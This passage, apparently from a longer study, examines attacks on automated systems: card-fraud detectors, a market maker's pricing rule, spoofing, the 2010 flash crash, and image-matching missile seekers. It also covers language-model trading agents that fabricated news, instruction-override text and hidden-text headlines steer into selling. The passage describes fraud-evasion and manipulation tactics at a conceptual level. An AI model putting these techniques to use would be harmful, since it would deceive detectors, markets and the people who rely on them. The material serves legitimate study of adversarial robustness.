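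Go's rules are fixed and complete, so an attack that works in practice games works in real ones. Designers of a simulated battle have to guess at weather, sensors and the decisions of enemy officers. Attacks developed in the simulation can fail when those guesses are wrong, much as RAND's patches lost their effect once the team printed them.

Losing a game used computing time but did the attacking program no other harm. It lost heavily while it was learning, and even the finished version gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it usually loses by a wide margin if the trap fails. Few commanders could bear a comparable sacrifice, or the many failed attempts needed to learn when it works.

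KataGo also played without supervision. Someone watching a military system might notice a mistake as obvious as the endangered loop and overrule the system. But an operator who had watched it outperform experts for years, and who saw it display a 99% chance of success, might not trust their own judgement enough to intervene.

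## Fraudsters and fraud detectors

Like the program that beat KataGo, card thieves lose little when an attempt fails. If a bank declines one stolen card, the thief tries another. Banks have dealt with such attempts every day for decades and publish their losses, so their records are evidence of what happens when both sides keep adapting.

### From payment to score

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Simple rules written by staff then deny payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. The bank authorises the rest, then compares each one with the cardholder's history, using figures such as average weekly spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. Staff write further rules that turn these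 figures into scores. For example, a payment less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95. A trained model also estimates the probability of fraud from all the figures together, so it can pick up combinations that no investigator has thought of. Investigators then phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a thief has used.

Frauds made up about 0.2% of the payments in the team's data. Suppose a model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 frauds along with 9,980 genuine payments, so only about 15% of its alerts would be right. Investigators don't have time to follow up that many alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day, and judged models by how many of those 100 had suffered fraud. A thief can therefore avoid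 a check even if the stolen card looks suspicious, as long as 100 others look more suspicious that day.

### Late and lopsided labels

The bank trains the model on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Investigators report back within a day, but only on the cards they checked. For other payments, the bank has to wait until a cardholder notices a strange charge on a statement and disputes it. If nobody complains within a set period, perhaps a month, the system records the payment as genuine. A fraud that the customer overlooks therefore trains the model to classify similar payments as genuine.

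Blocking distorts the data further. Payments that the first rules deny never enter the model's training data, and a blocked card produces no more frauds. If a rule stops all purchases from a certain kind of website, the model soon has no recent examples of fraud there. When staff later remove the rule because it stops too many honest customers, the model may miss the frauds that return.

The investigators' labels are also unrepresentative, because investigators check only the cards that the model flags. If thieves invent a fraud that the model scores low, investigators won't phone those cardholders, and the first labels for that fraud will come from complaints.

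Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that it helps to keep the two kinds of label apart. They trained one classifier on investigators' recent reports and another on the older but complete data, then averaged the two estimates:

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{recent}}(\text{fraud}\mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{delayed}}(\text{fraud}\mid x).$$

In tests on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, this average put more compromised cards in the top hundred than a single classifier trained on both kinds of label. The classifier trained only on investigators' reports also did well at the top of the list, but it was by far the worst at ranking the full set of payments.

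The team then joined payments from non-consecutive months to create ten artificial streams, each with a sudden change in the middle. After the change, the share of compromised cards among the alerts fell by 7.7% for the combined model and 12.5% for one trained only on delayed labels, so fresh labels reduced the damage. But the change was only the ordinary difference between one month and another, and thieves who had studied the model might have done more harm. Most of the tests also assumed that the delayed labels arrive after a week.

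### What a delay costs

Suppose a new pattern of fraud costs the bank $36,000 a day, from 400 frauds at $90 each. The bank loses $1.62 million if it takes 45 days to adapt, but $360,000 if it takes 10.

Speed also affects whether thieves try the scheme at all. If they can resell the goods for half their value and setup costs $250,000, they make $560,000 in the slow case and lose $70,000 in the fast one.

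Much of the delay may be the time it takes to notice the pattern. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banking trade body UK Finance, records 3.8 million cases of card fraud in 2025, or more than 10,000 a day. Another 400 in a day would raise that day's total by about 4%, which could look like ordinary variation until somebody sorted the complaints by type.

Programs that detect malware and network intrusions have the same trouble with ageing data. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that the data for both tasks shift over time, and that their recency matters as well as their quality. It recommends dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how fast old examples lose their value, and from that how long a system will last before it needs complete retraining.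 If only recent data are useful, engineers have fewer examples to train on, which limits the system's accuracy.

Steier and colleagues also suggest standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This compares two samples of one measurement, for instance payment amounts in March and April, by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It could detect a flood of strange payments, but would probably miss a new kind of card fraud, because so few payments are fraudulent and many of those look normal.

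### Tests, imitation and false history

Thieves with a batch of stolen card numbers often first spend a dollar or two on each. An accepted payment shows that the card still works, and the amount is too small for most cardholders to notice. Thieves can also vary the amount, the shop and the time of day to learn roughly which purchases the bank will approve. A run of tiny purchases at one shop is a warning sign, so careful thieves spread them out.

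A thief who knows where the victim lives and shops can mimic the victim's habits by ordering ordinary goods to an address in the same town. UK Finance describes a scheme that makes the purchase look even more natural. The criminal advertises a discounted product on a fake social media profile, and a shopper orders and pays for it. The criminal then buys the product from a legitimate shop with somebody else's card details and keeps the shopper's money. If the goods go straight to the shopper, the delivery address has no history of fraud.

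Other fraudsters open a credit account, make small purchases and repay on time for months until the bank raises their limit. Then they spend the full amount and disappear. This is conditioning, like Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war, and every record in the account's history is accurate until the last few days. The method is slow, and each account can be used this way only once.

### The cheapest change that works

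Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this contest as a game. Their classifier adds up points for each feature of a case and flags the case if the total exceeds a threshold. Let $g$ be the number of points above the threshold. Changing feature $i$ removes $\Delta_i$ points and costs the adversary $W_i$. The adversary looks for the set of changes, $C$, that solves

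$$\min_{C} \sum_{i \in C} W_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i \ge g,$$

and makes those changes only if they cost less than escaping detection is worth.

For example, suppose a thief's order for a $600 phone scores 3 points too high to pass the bank's fraud model. Ordering at an hour when the cardholder usually shops removes 1 point and costs nothing. Using a delivery address in the cardholder's town removes 2 points and costs $50. Settling for a $200 phone removes 3 points but gives up $400. The thief changes the hour and the address, for $50. If the bank adjusts its model so that the order scores 4 points too high, those two changes are no longer enough, and the cheapest disguise is to change the hour and settle for the $200 phone. The thief can still commit the fraud, but the profit falls from $550 to $200.

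Dalvi and colleagues also calculated the classifier's best reply to an adversary who reasons like this. In spam-filtering experiments, the resulting classifier could greatly outperform an ordinary one. They argue that methods for coping with gradual change are not enough, because those methods don't account for data that changes in response to the classifier. Their own method assumes that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to evade it. Thieves do a less exact version of this when they make test purchases.

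In Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015), the classifier's owner chooses a rule first, anticipating how people will change to satisfy it. For example, a school might select pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success, but parents can buy books nobody will read. If the school wants families with at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 more, it should require 150, so that only families who already had about 100 find it worth buying the rest. Hardt and colleagues proved that near-optimal rules can be computed efficiently for a broad class of cost functions, including the one in this example. For cost functions in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists if, as most experts believe, P ≠ NP.

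The school in the example can raise its standards because qualified families buy books too, but a bank that sets a stricter threshold turns away some honest shoppers, who won't change their habits to suit a fraud model. Banks would do better to rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily write more words but would find it hard to gain followers or do without links. When they simulated spammers responding to the filter, their classifier outperformed a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of how hard each feature was to change were partly wrong.

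Banks keep their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when people have to estimate a hidden rule from examples.

### What attackers do in practice

Real attackers seem to use much less mathematics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked at phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks and other companies to steal passwords and card details. In July 2022 a commercial detector that analyses screenshots marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The team examined about 4,600 of them and found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. These pages had blurred, stretched or cropped logos, missing company names, or misspellings such as "Passwrd". The other 4,500 or so were simply out of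 distribution, for example because a company had changed its logo.

None of these tricks requires a gradient, which measures how small changes to an input would alter the model's answer. Many crafted perturbations rely on gradients. But the sample included only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain how the pages were made, and argue that attackers have little reason to compute gradients when a blurred logo works. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

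Layered defences make such calculations harder. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and abnormal activity before a classifier examines the content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. A bank's mixture of rules, models and investigators should cause thieves similar difficulty, although Apruzzese and colleagues did not study card payments.

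### Chip cards and the move online

Sometimes the easiest change for a fraudster is to switch to another kind of fraud. The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it with a hidden reader can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next payment. British banks began issuing chip cards nationally in late 2003, and from February 2006 most shoppers had to enter a PIN.

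| Year | Losses to counterfeit cards | Losses to remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about £130m | about £151m |
| 2008 | about £170m | about £328m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

The figures for 2004 and 2008 come from APACS, then the payment industry's trade body, and the later ones from UK Finance. Remote purchases are those that criminals make online, by phone or by post with stolen card details.

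Counterfeit fraud was higher in 2008 than in 2004 because British cards still had a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy and use in countries without chip terminals. UK Finance attributes the fall since 2008 to chips in Britain and their spread abroad. Losses from remote purchases, where the chip gave no protection, more than doubled between 2004 and 2008.

Displacement explains only part of that rise, since people were also buying much more online. The figures also measure losses, not how well fraud models worked. But the move online changed which payments were risky and which signs indicated fraud. A model trained on copied cards at tills and cash machines would have learned to compare the locations of terminals, which helps little when the thief never uses a terminal.

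Banks later began sending customers a one-time passcode to confirm online purchases. Criminals now trick people into revealing the code, then use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance still partly credits the codes for the fall in the average loss per remote purchase case, from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million over the same period, so total losses barely changed.

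### Payments that customers make themselves

Criminals can evade models that look for strangers using an account by persuading customers to send the money themselves. The real customer logs in from the usual phone and passes every security check. British victims lost £576 million to this kind of fraud in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, while losses from transactions that customers had not authorised fell by 5% to £703 million.

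In some of these scams, the victim means to pay a solicitor or bank but receives a criminal's account details. Banks can help by checking that the name on the account matches the intended recipient. This type caused more than half of such losses in 2020 but less than a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the intended recipient for goods or an investment that does not exist, so the name check finds nothing wrong. Losses from this second type rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. This again looks like displacement, though we cannot tell from the figures whether the same criminals switched.

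Investment scams often begin with small, ordinary-looking payments, which make the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each. Early small payments condition the victim, and they also condition the bank's model because each one becomes part of the customer's normal history. Fraud labels arrive even later than for stolen cards, since victims may take years to realise they were scammed. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 therefore come from scams that began much earlier.

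It is hard to tell how much generative AI contributes to fraud. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminals use AI to personalise scams, impersonate people and present fake faces when opening accounts. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, but did not estimate how many involved AI. Losses fell in two areas where convincing fakes should help most. Criminals posing as police or bank staff took less than in any year since 2020, and losses from card accounts opened in other people's names fell by 17%. Better defences may have hidden the effect of AI in those areas. AI may also have helped criminals run investment and romance scams, which require long conversations with each victim.

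### Why the system doesn't collapse

Fraud on British cards cost 5.7p for every £100 spent in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016. The average case was £158, and a bank that discovers a fraud can block the card at once, so one mistake rarely leads to a large loss. Banks could stop more fraud by declining more payments, but each wrong refusal loses a sale and annoys a customer, so beyond some point it is cheaper to refund the victim.

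Frequent attacks also give defenders plenty to learn from. The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe usually retrains its model at the end of each day. Banks also share information, so a theft from one can help another protect its customers. In 2025 UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them. Banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud that year and lost £595 million, so they stopped 69% by value, up from 61% in 2016. These percentages may overstate the banks' success if a thief who tries several times counts as several attempts.

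Banks refund almost every victim of card fraud, which keeps customers willing to use cards. Because the banks bear the loss, they have a reason to improve their fraud detection models. But UK Finance points out that refunds do not stop the crime, since the thieves keep the money.

People tricked into sending money have less protection. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse many of them, but not for payments abroad. Victims of investment scams lost almost £15,000 each on average in 2025 and got back less than half of the total.

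## Day traders against a market maker's algorithm

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, beat an automated trading program. They bought and sold real shares at prices the program had offered. This was less clearly a crime than card theft, and it took three courts to settle whether they should be punished.

The program belonged to Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, and worked as a *market maker*. All day it offered to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the spread. A market maker has to keep adjusting both prices. For example, if people keep buying from it, its prices are probably too low, so it should raise them.

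### Probing the live program

Veiby and Larsen did not know each other but found the same weakness. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), each noticed that some prices for thinly traded shares moved automatically after every trade, regardless of its size or whether the buyer took all the shares on offer. Both guessed that a computer was setting the prices. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, in remarks repeated by Information Age, that after trading against the system a few times "you see how it behaves".

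Such tests are cheap, because a trader who buys 100 shares, watches the price and sells them again usually loses little more than the spread and the broker's fee. After each trade, the two men received confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side, so they knew whose program they were studying. Unlike KataGo's attackers, who practised on a frozen copy, they had to experiment on the real system, where Timber Hill might have noticed. But the program's rule was so simple that a few trades revealed it.

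### How the trick made money

In an invented example, the program offers a share at 100 kroner and bids 99.25 for it, and it raises both prices by 0.25 after every purchase. A trader buys 5,000 shares at 100, then makes eight more purchases of 100 shares each. By then the program has raised its bid nine times, to 101.50, and the trader sells everything.

| Step | Shares | Price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
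| Buy the first block | 5,000 | 100.00 | −500,000 |
| Make eight small purchases | 800 | 100.25 to 102.00 | −80,900 |
| Sell everything | 5,800 | 101.50 | +588,700 |
| Profit | | | 7,800 |

More generally, let $N$ be the size of the first block, $k$ the number of small purchases, $m$ the size of each, $d$ the price step and $s$ the spread. The profit before fees is

$$N\big[(k+1)d - s\big] + mk\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(k+1)d - s\big].$$

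In the example, the first term is 7,500 and the second is 300. Nearly all the profit comes from the first block, and the small purchases raise its resale price. The first two small purchases only make up for the spread.

The real program also lowered its prices as the traders sold, so the last shares sold for less than the first. If it bought 1,000 shares at a time and cut its bid by 0.25 after each sale, the profit in the example would be 4,300. Veiby and Larsen also used the trick in reverse. They sold a block of shares, pushed the price down with small sales, then bought the shares back. They had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader's order broke the pattern, and they sometimes lost money.

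### A wrong assumption about buyers

Timber Hill's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn. The rule was designed on the assumption that a purchase of any size reflected real demand, and the traders violated that assumption. The customers its designers had in mind were the program's training distribution in the wider sense, as a modest number of radar echoes was for the German defences in 1943. The trick was a form of mimicry, because the small purchases looked like demand but had another purpose.

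A rule that took account of trade size would have defeated the strategy. If a purchase of 5,000 shares raised prices by 0.25 and a purchase of 100 raised them by 0.005, the bid in the example would have reached only 99.54, and the trader would have lost money. Economists call an opportunity like the trader's *dynamic arbitrage*, which *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) defines as buying and selling over time, ending with no holding, and expecting a profit purely from the way trades move prices. It can arise when the effect on price is out of proportion to the size of the trade. The paper examines whether a program could discover such opportunities by trial and error. Errors in estimating the price effects can severely reduce the gain, according to the paper, but Timber Hill's rule was simple enough for two people to work out by eye.

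Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, which earned him NOK 243,000 before fees. Larsen's 30 instances, between 9 January and 14 March 2008, earned him NOK 156,442. The average gain per instance was about NOK 5,500.

The Oslo stock exchange noticed the problem before Timber Hill corrected the program. Its surveillance system raised alarms from December, and in February the exchange assigned an investigator. *Robotsaken* ("The robot case"; Kjøde, 2010), a set of slides published by Norway's financial regulator, reports that the exchange examined well over 100 cases. In most of them, three member firms accounted for 80–90% of the volume. On 14 March the price of one share, Odfjell B, swung so much that the exchange paused trading in it. Yet the trick kept working until at least the end of March, more than four months after the first instance.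 Only Timber Hill could change its program, which it later did.

### Three courts

In October 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both men. TradeWinds reported that Veiby received a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days. The court also confiscated NOK 165,000 and NOK 105,000. According to Kjøde's slides, the judges stressed that the men were charged with misleading the market as a whole, not Timber Hill. An appeal court acquitted the traders a year later, and the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court.

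All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because the small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand and produced an artificial price. It did not matter that the price soon returned to normal. The judges cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time. In that case, a trader held a share at €73 for one second, bought 4,350 shares, and within minutes could sell them for almost 10% more.

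On 2 May 2012 the court nevertheless acquitted the two men by three votes to two. The majority relied on a general principle of Norwegian criminal law, that a court should not punish conduct that a broadly worded ban covers but was never meant to cover. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority and reached her conclusion "under doubt", noted that expert witnesses and others in the market considered such trading acceptable. The two men had traded openly, on a small scale, and had given no false information. The experts thought other traders would not have concluded that the share was too cheap, because the two men usually bought less than the program offered. Webster also argued that a firm may reasonably choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from it. Banks similarly tolerate some card fraud.

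Judge Tønder, dissenting, replied that the traders had created artificial prices solely to profit from them, and that they could have told the regulator if they wanted to expose a flaw. He also rejected the idea that they had merely outplayed a poor trader. A person would soon have realised that the strategy kept losing money and changed it, but the program carried on until someone responsible for it noticed. Others may also have been affected, since the head of derivatives at another bank had repeatedly contacted the exchange about the price swings.

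AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reported that Norway's traders had come to see the pair as Robin Hood figures. But the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), pointed out in *Robotsaken* that the court's majority had been in doubt and had ruled on the particular facts. The matters he listed as still open included a forthcoming EU regulation and the possibility of confiscating gains without a criminal conviction.

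### Orders meant to be cancelled

Veiby and Larsen moved prices by trading, whereas *spoofing* moves them with orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. Exchanges display waiting orders in an *order book*, and many programs treat a surplus of buyers as a sign that the price will rise. A spoofer who wants to sell therefore places large orders to buy, waits for the price to rise, sells, and cancels the buy orders.

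In 2011, Michael Coscia, an American trader, had a programmer write software that placed large orders to move prices and then cancelled them. Judge Ripple's appeal court opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round. Coscia offered five copper contracts at 32755, in the exchange's units, which was above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the apparent demand allowed him to sell at 32755. The program next bid for five contracts at 32750, placed orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices, bought its five, and cancelled the sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned five units per contract. Over about ten weeks, the program repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

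Coscia had noticed while watching his screen that more trades occurred when one side of the order book was larger. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The programmer took this to mean that they should get a reaction from other algorithms. The large orders looked genuine and changed the balance of the book, so spoofing combines mimicry with saturation. The decoys cost nothing unless someone accepted them, but at times Coscia risked up to $50 million on them. His program limited the risk by cancelling them after a few milliseconds or as soon as someone accepted part of one.

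Because of those precautions, 0.5% of Coscia's 24,814 large orders on one exchange led to trades, compared with about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. Other traders usually placed orders of one size and cancelled them at one rate. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and fraud, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld both the conviction and the sentence.

*TradeGauntlet* (2026) cites Byrd, who trained one program that discovered spoofing and another that recognises and discourages it, and Wang and Wellman, who modelled how manipulators and detectors adapt to each other. Real markets provide few reliable labels for training such detectors. *TradeGauntlet*, for example, uses Nasdaq data but has no outside record of which orders were manipulative. Training against an adversary can prepare a market maker for hostile trading without these labels. *Robust Market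 Making* (2025) describes how Spooner and Savani trained one in a game where the adversary's gains were the market maker's losses, much as DeepMind trained AlphaStar against exploiters.

### Outwitting a program and deceiving a market

Courts let traders conceal a good deal. An investor who wants a million shares may buy them in small lots so that nobody sees the full demand and raises the price. The Norwegian judges noted that this also gives a misleading signal, but that lawmakers clearly did not mean to punish it. Bell and Whaley divide deception into hiding the true and showing the false. Markets tolerate the first, but spoofing is a form of the second, and US law has explicitly banned it since 2010. The Timber Hill case falls between the two, because the small purchases displayed a false interest in the shares but were real trades that put the traders' money at risk.

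Congress defined spoofing by the intention to cancel an order, while the European rules that Norway adopted focus on the effect of a trade, because lawmakers expected intention to be hard to prove. Automation may make intention easier to prove, since Coscia's cancellation rules were written into his software and its designer could testify about them.

Neither court treated the fact that a machine was deceived as a complete defence. Traders are legally safest if they trade openly, accept the risk of every order, and exploit a weakness that affects only the program's owner. They are at legal risk once their orders give everyone else in the market false information. That boundary is hard to apply when thousands of programs monitor the same order book, because a signal aimed at one reaches all of them.

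### The crash of 6 May 2010

Programs that react to one another can also end up outside the conditions they were designed for without anyone intending it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account, by staff of two US regulators, begins with a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the account at length and analyses the underlying trades.

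The fund's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from fast automated traders passing the same contracts back and forth. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the fund's rule, that volume would have justified selling about 2,400 more contracts.

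Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. On calm days, these traders often buy the last few contracts available at a price just before the price rises, or sell to the last few buyers just before it falls. This speeds up price changes by milliseconds and does little harm. When prices were already falling, the same habit used up the remaining buy orders and pushed prices down faster. By 2:45 p.m., buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

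At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and after the pause it rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, because traders can then supply new orders together instead of racing to trade first.

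Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, offer another possible explanation for the recovery. During the fall, a public feed of share trades became increasingly delayed, so traders were seeing out-of-date prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed began to label those trades as late. Prices recovered from about that moment. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery.

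The pause also covered only one market. Trading continued in individual shares, and some had so few buyers left that their prices collapsed. Accenture briefly sold for one cent, while Apple traded at almost $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier. Even so, a shared exchange could halt everyone who traded there, and no one has that authority over rival armies.

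### Sarao's part in the crash

Five years later, the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2015), accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. According to the CFTC's complaint, his program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at successive prices. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, he accounted for 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders during a cycle that ended at 1:40 p.m. in Chicago (2:40 in New York). The steepest fall began about two minutes later.

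Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price, where his orders stood, had little or no effect on later prices. Coscia, by contrast, placed his decoys close to the price he wanted. Aldrich and colleagues have strong evidence about the usual effect of distant orders, but they concede that they cannot rule out that some algorithms watched for distant imbalances and left the market because of them.

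In a settlement described in the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. His admission is compatible with the conclusion of Aldrich and colleagues, because he could have moved the price a little without causing its collapse. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had already spent four months in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats earned him leniency.

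### False news and language-model traders

Someone can also move prices by manipulating the news that traders read. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The attackers mimicked a trusted source and did not need to know how any trading program worked.

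Some retail investors now let language models trade for them, and these models read far more text than older trading programs did. Wang and Saxena tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, in roughly 10,000 decisions about 15 American shares. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, while text that tried to override its instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. The 62% includes cases in which the agent changed only the number of shares.

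Two false reports of about 30 words changed the agent's decision on all 15 shares. When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or a "BREAKING" tag from such a report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. The agent was relying on features that usually accompany real news, as the North Vietnamese controllers relied on radio calls and jamming pods to recognise bombers. A larger model, GPT-4o, resisted some other kinds of false information but changed its decision in response to 93% of these false reports, and GPT-5 did no better.

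Attackers can also manipulate the form of the news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, which cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by 17.7 at worst. These changes are closer to crafted perturbations, since a person would not notice them. In another experiment, rearranging market data without changing any numbers shifted the prices an agent set.

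Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares and was shown an unsourced headline reporting an investigation of the company. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the others in every case, usually selling all their shares. The models differed more when shown the Associated Press tweet with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President". DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, but Luna nearly always kept its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation.

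With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. Most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently learned about that hoax but not how to check similar claims, so changing one name was enough to make the old trick work again. Retraining KataGo on known attacks had a similarly narrow effect.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed the decisions the researchers had measured. A false headline made the share price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The agents all sold all their shares within about four minutes, faster than other traders could buy. When agents made decisions at more varied intervals, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. The simulation represents a thinly traded share, and it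 would take more agents to crash a deeper market.

In 300 such runs with 200 or 400 agents, a trading pause like those on US exchanges never started. The rule compares the current price with the average of the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price. A faster rule, which froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall within one minute, reduced the average drop with 400 agents from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also occasionally stopped trading when nothing was wrong.

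Wang and Saxena also tested limits on each agent's losses. Stopping an agent from trading once it had lost 3% helped contain the crashes. Automatically selling the agent's shares at that point, a common alternative, made the crashes much worse, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

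## Tyres, decoys and mannequins in the war in Ukraine

Wang and Saxena could count how often a false headline changed a trading agent's decision, because they ran the agents themselves. Satellite images and videos of the war in Ukraine show outsiders what Russia and Ukraine have done to mislead each other's weapons, but rarely whether a particular weapon missed as a result.

### Tyres on parked bombers

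In late August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres across its wings and the top of its fuselage. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base, some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, many times. Pictures of other aircraft under tyres followed. Some observers thought the tyres were physical protection. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that they were more likely a defence against missiles that find their targets by comparing pictures. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine had begun to use a version of its Neptune missile that reportedly carried an infrared camera, and it had received Storm Shadow missiles, which also have one. The timing fits both explanations, since drones and missiles threatened the base in the same months.

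An image-matching missile flies most of the way by ordinary navigation. Near the target, the camera in its nose takes infrared pictures, and a computer compares them with images that planners loaded before launch. The seeker, as engineers call the camera and its computer, emits no signal, so it is hard to detect and radio jamming does not affect it. In outline, the computer slides the stored picture over the new one, scores the match at each position, and steers towards the best. Manufacturers keep their methods secret, but a textbook way to score a match is

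$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)(T_i-\bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)^2}},$$

where $I_i$ is the brightness of point $i$ in the new picture, $T_i$ is its brightness in the stored one, and a bar marks an average. A perfect match scores 1.

Rubber and metal warm up and cool down at different rates, so tyres break an evenly bright wing into patches in a thermal image. In an invented example, eight points run in a line from cool concrete across a warm wing and back to concrete. Tyres as cool as the concrete cover two of the four points on the wing, leaving only two warm.

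| Surface | Brightness at the eight points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare wing, as in the stored picture | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Wing with tyres | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.58 |
| Faint painted outline of a wing | 0, 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

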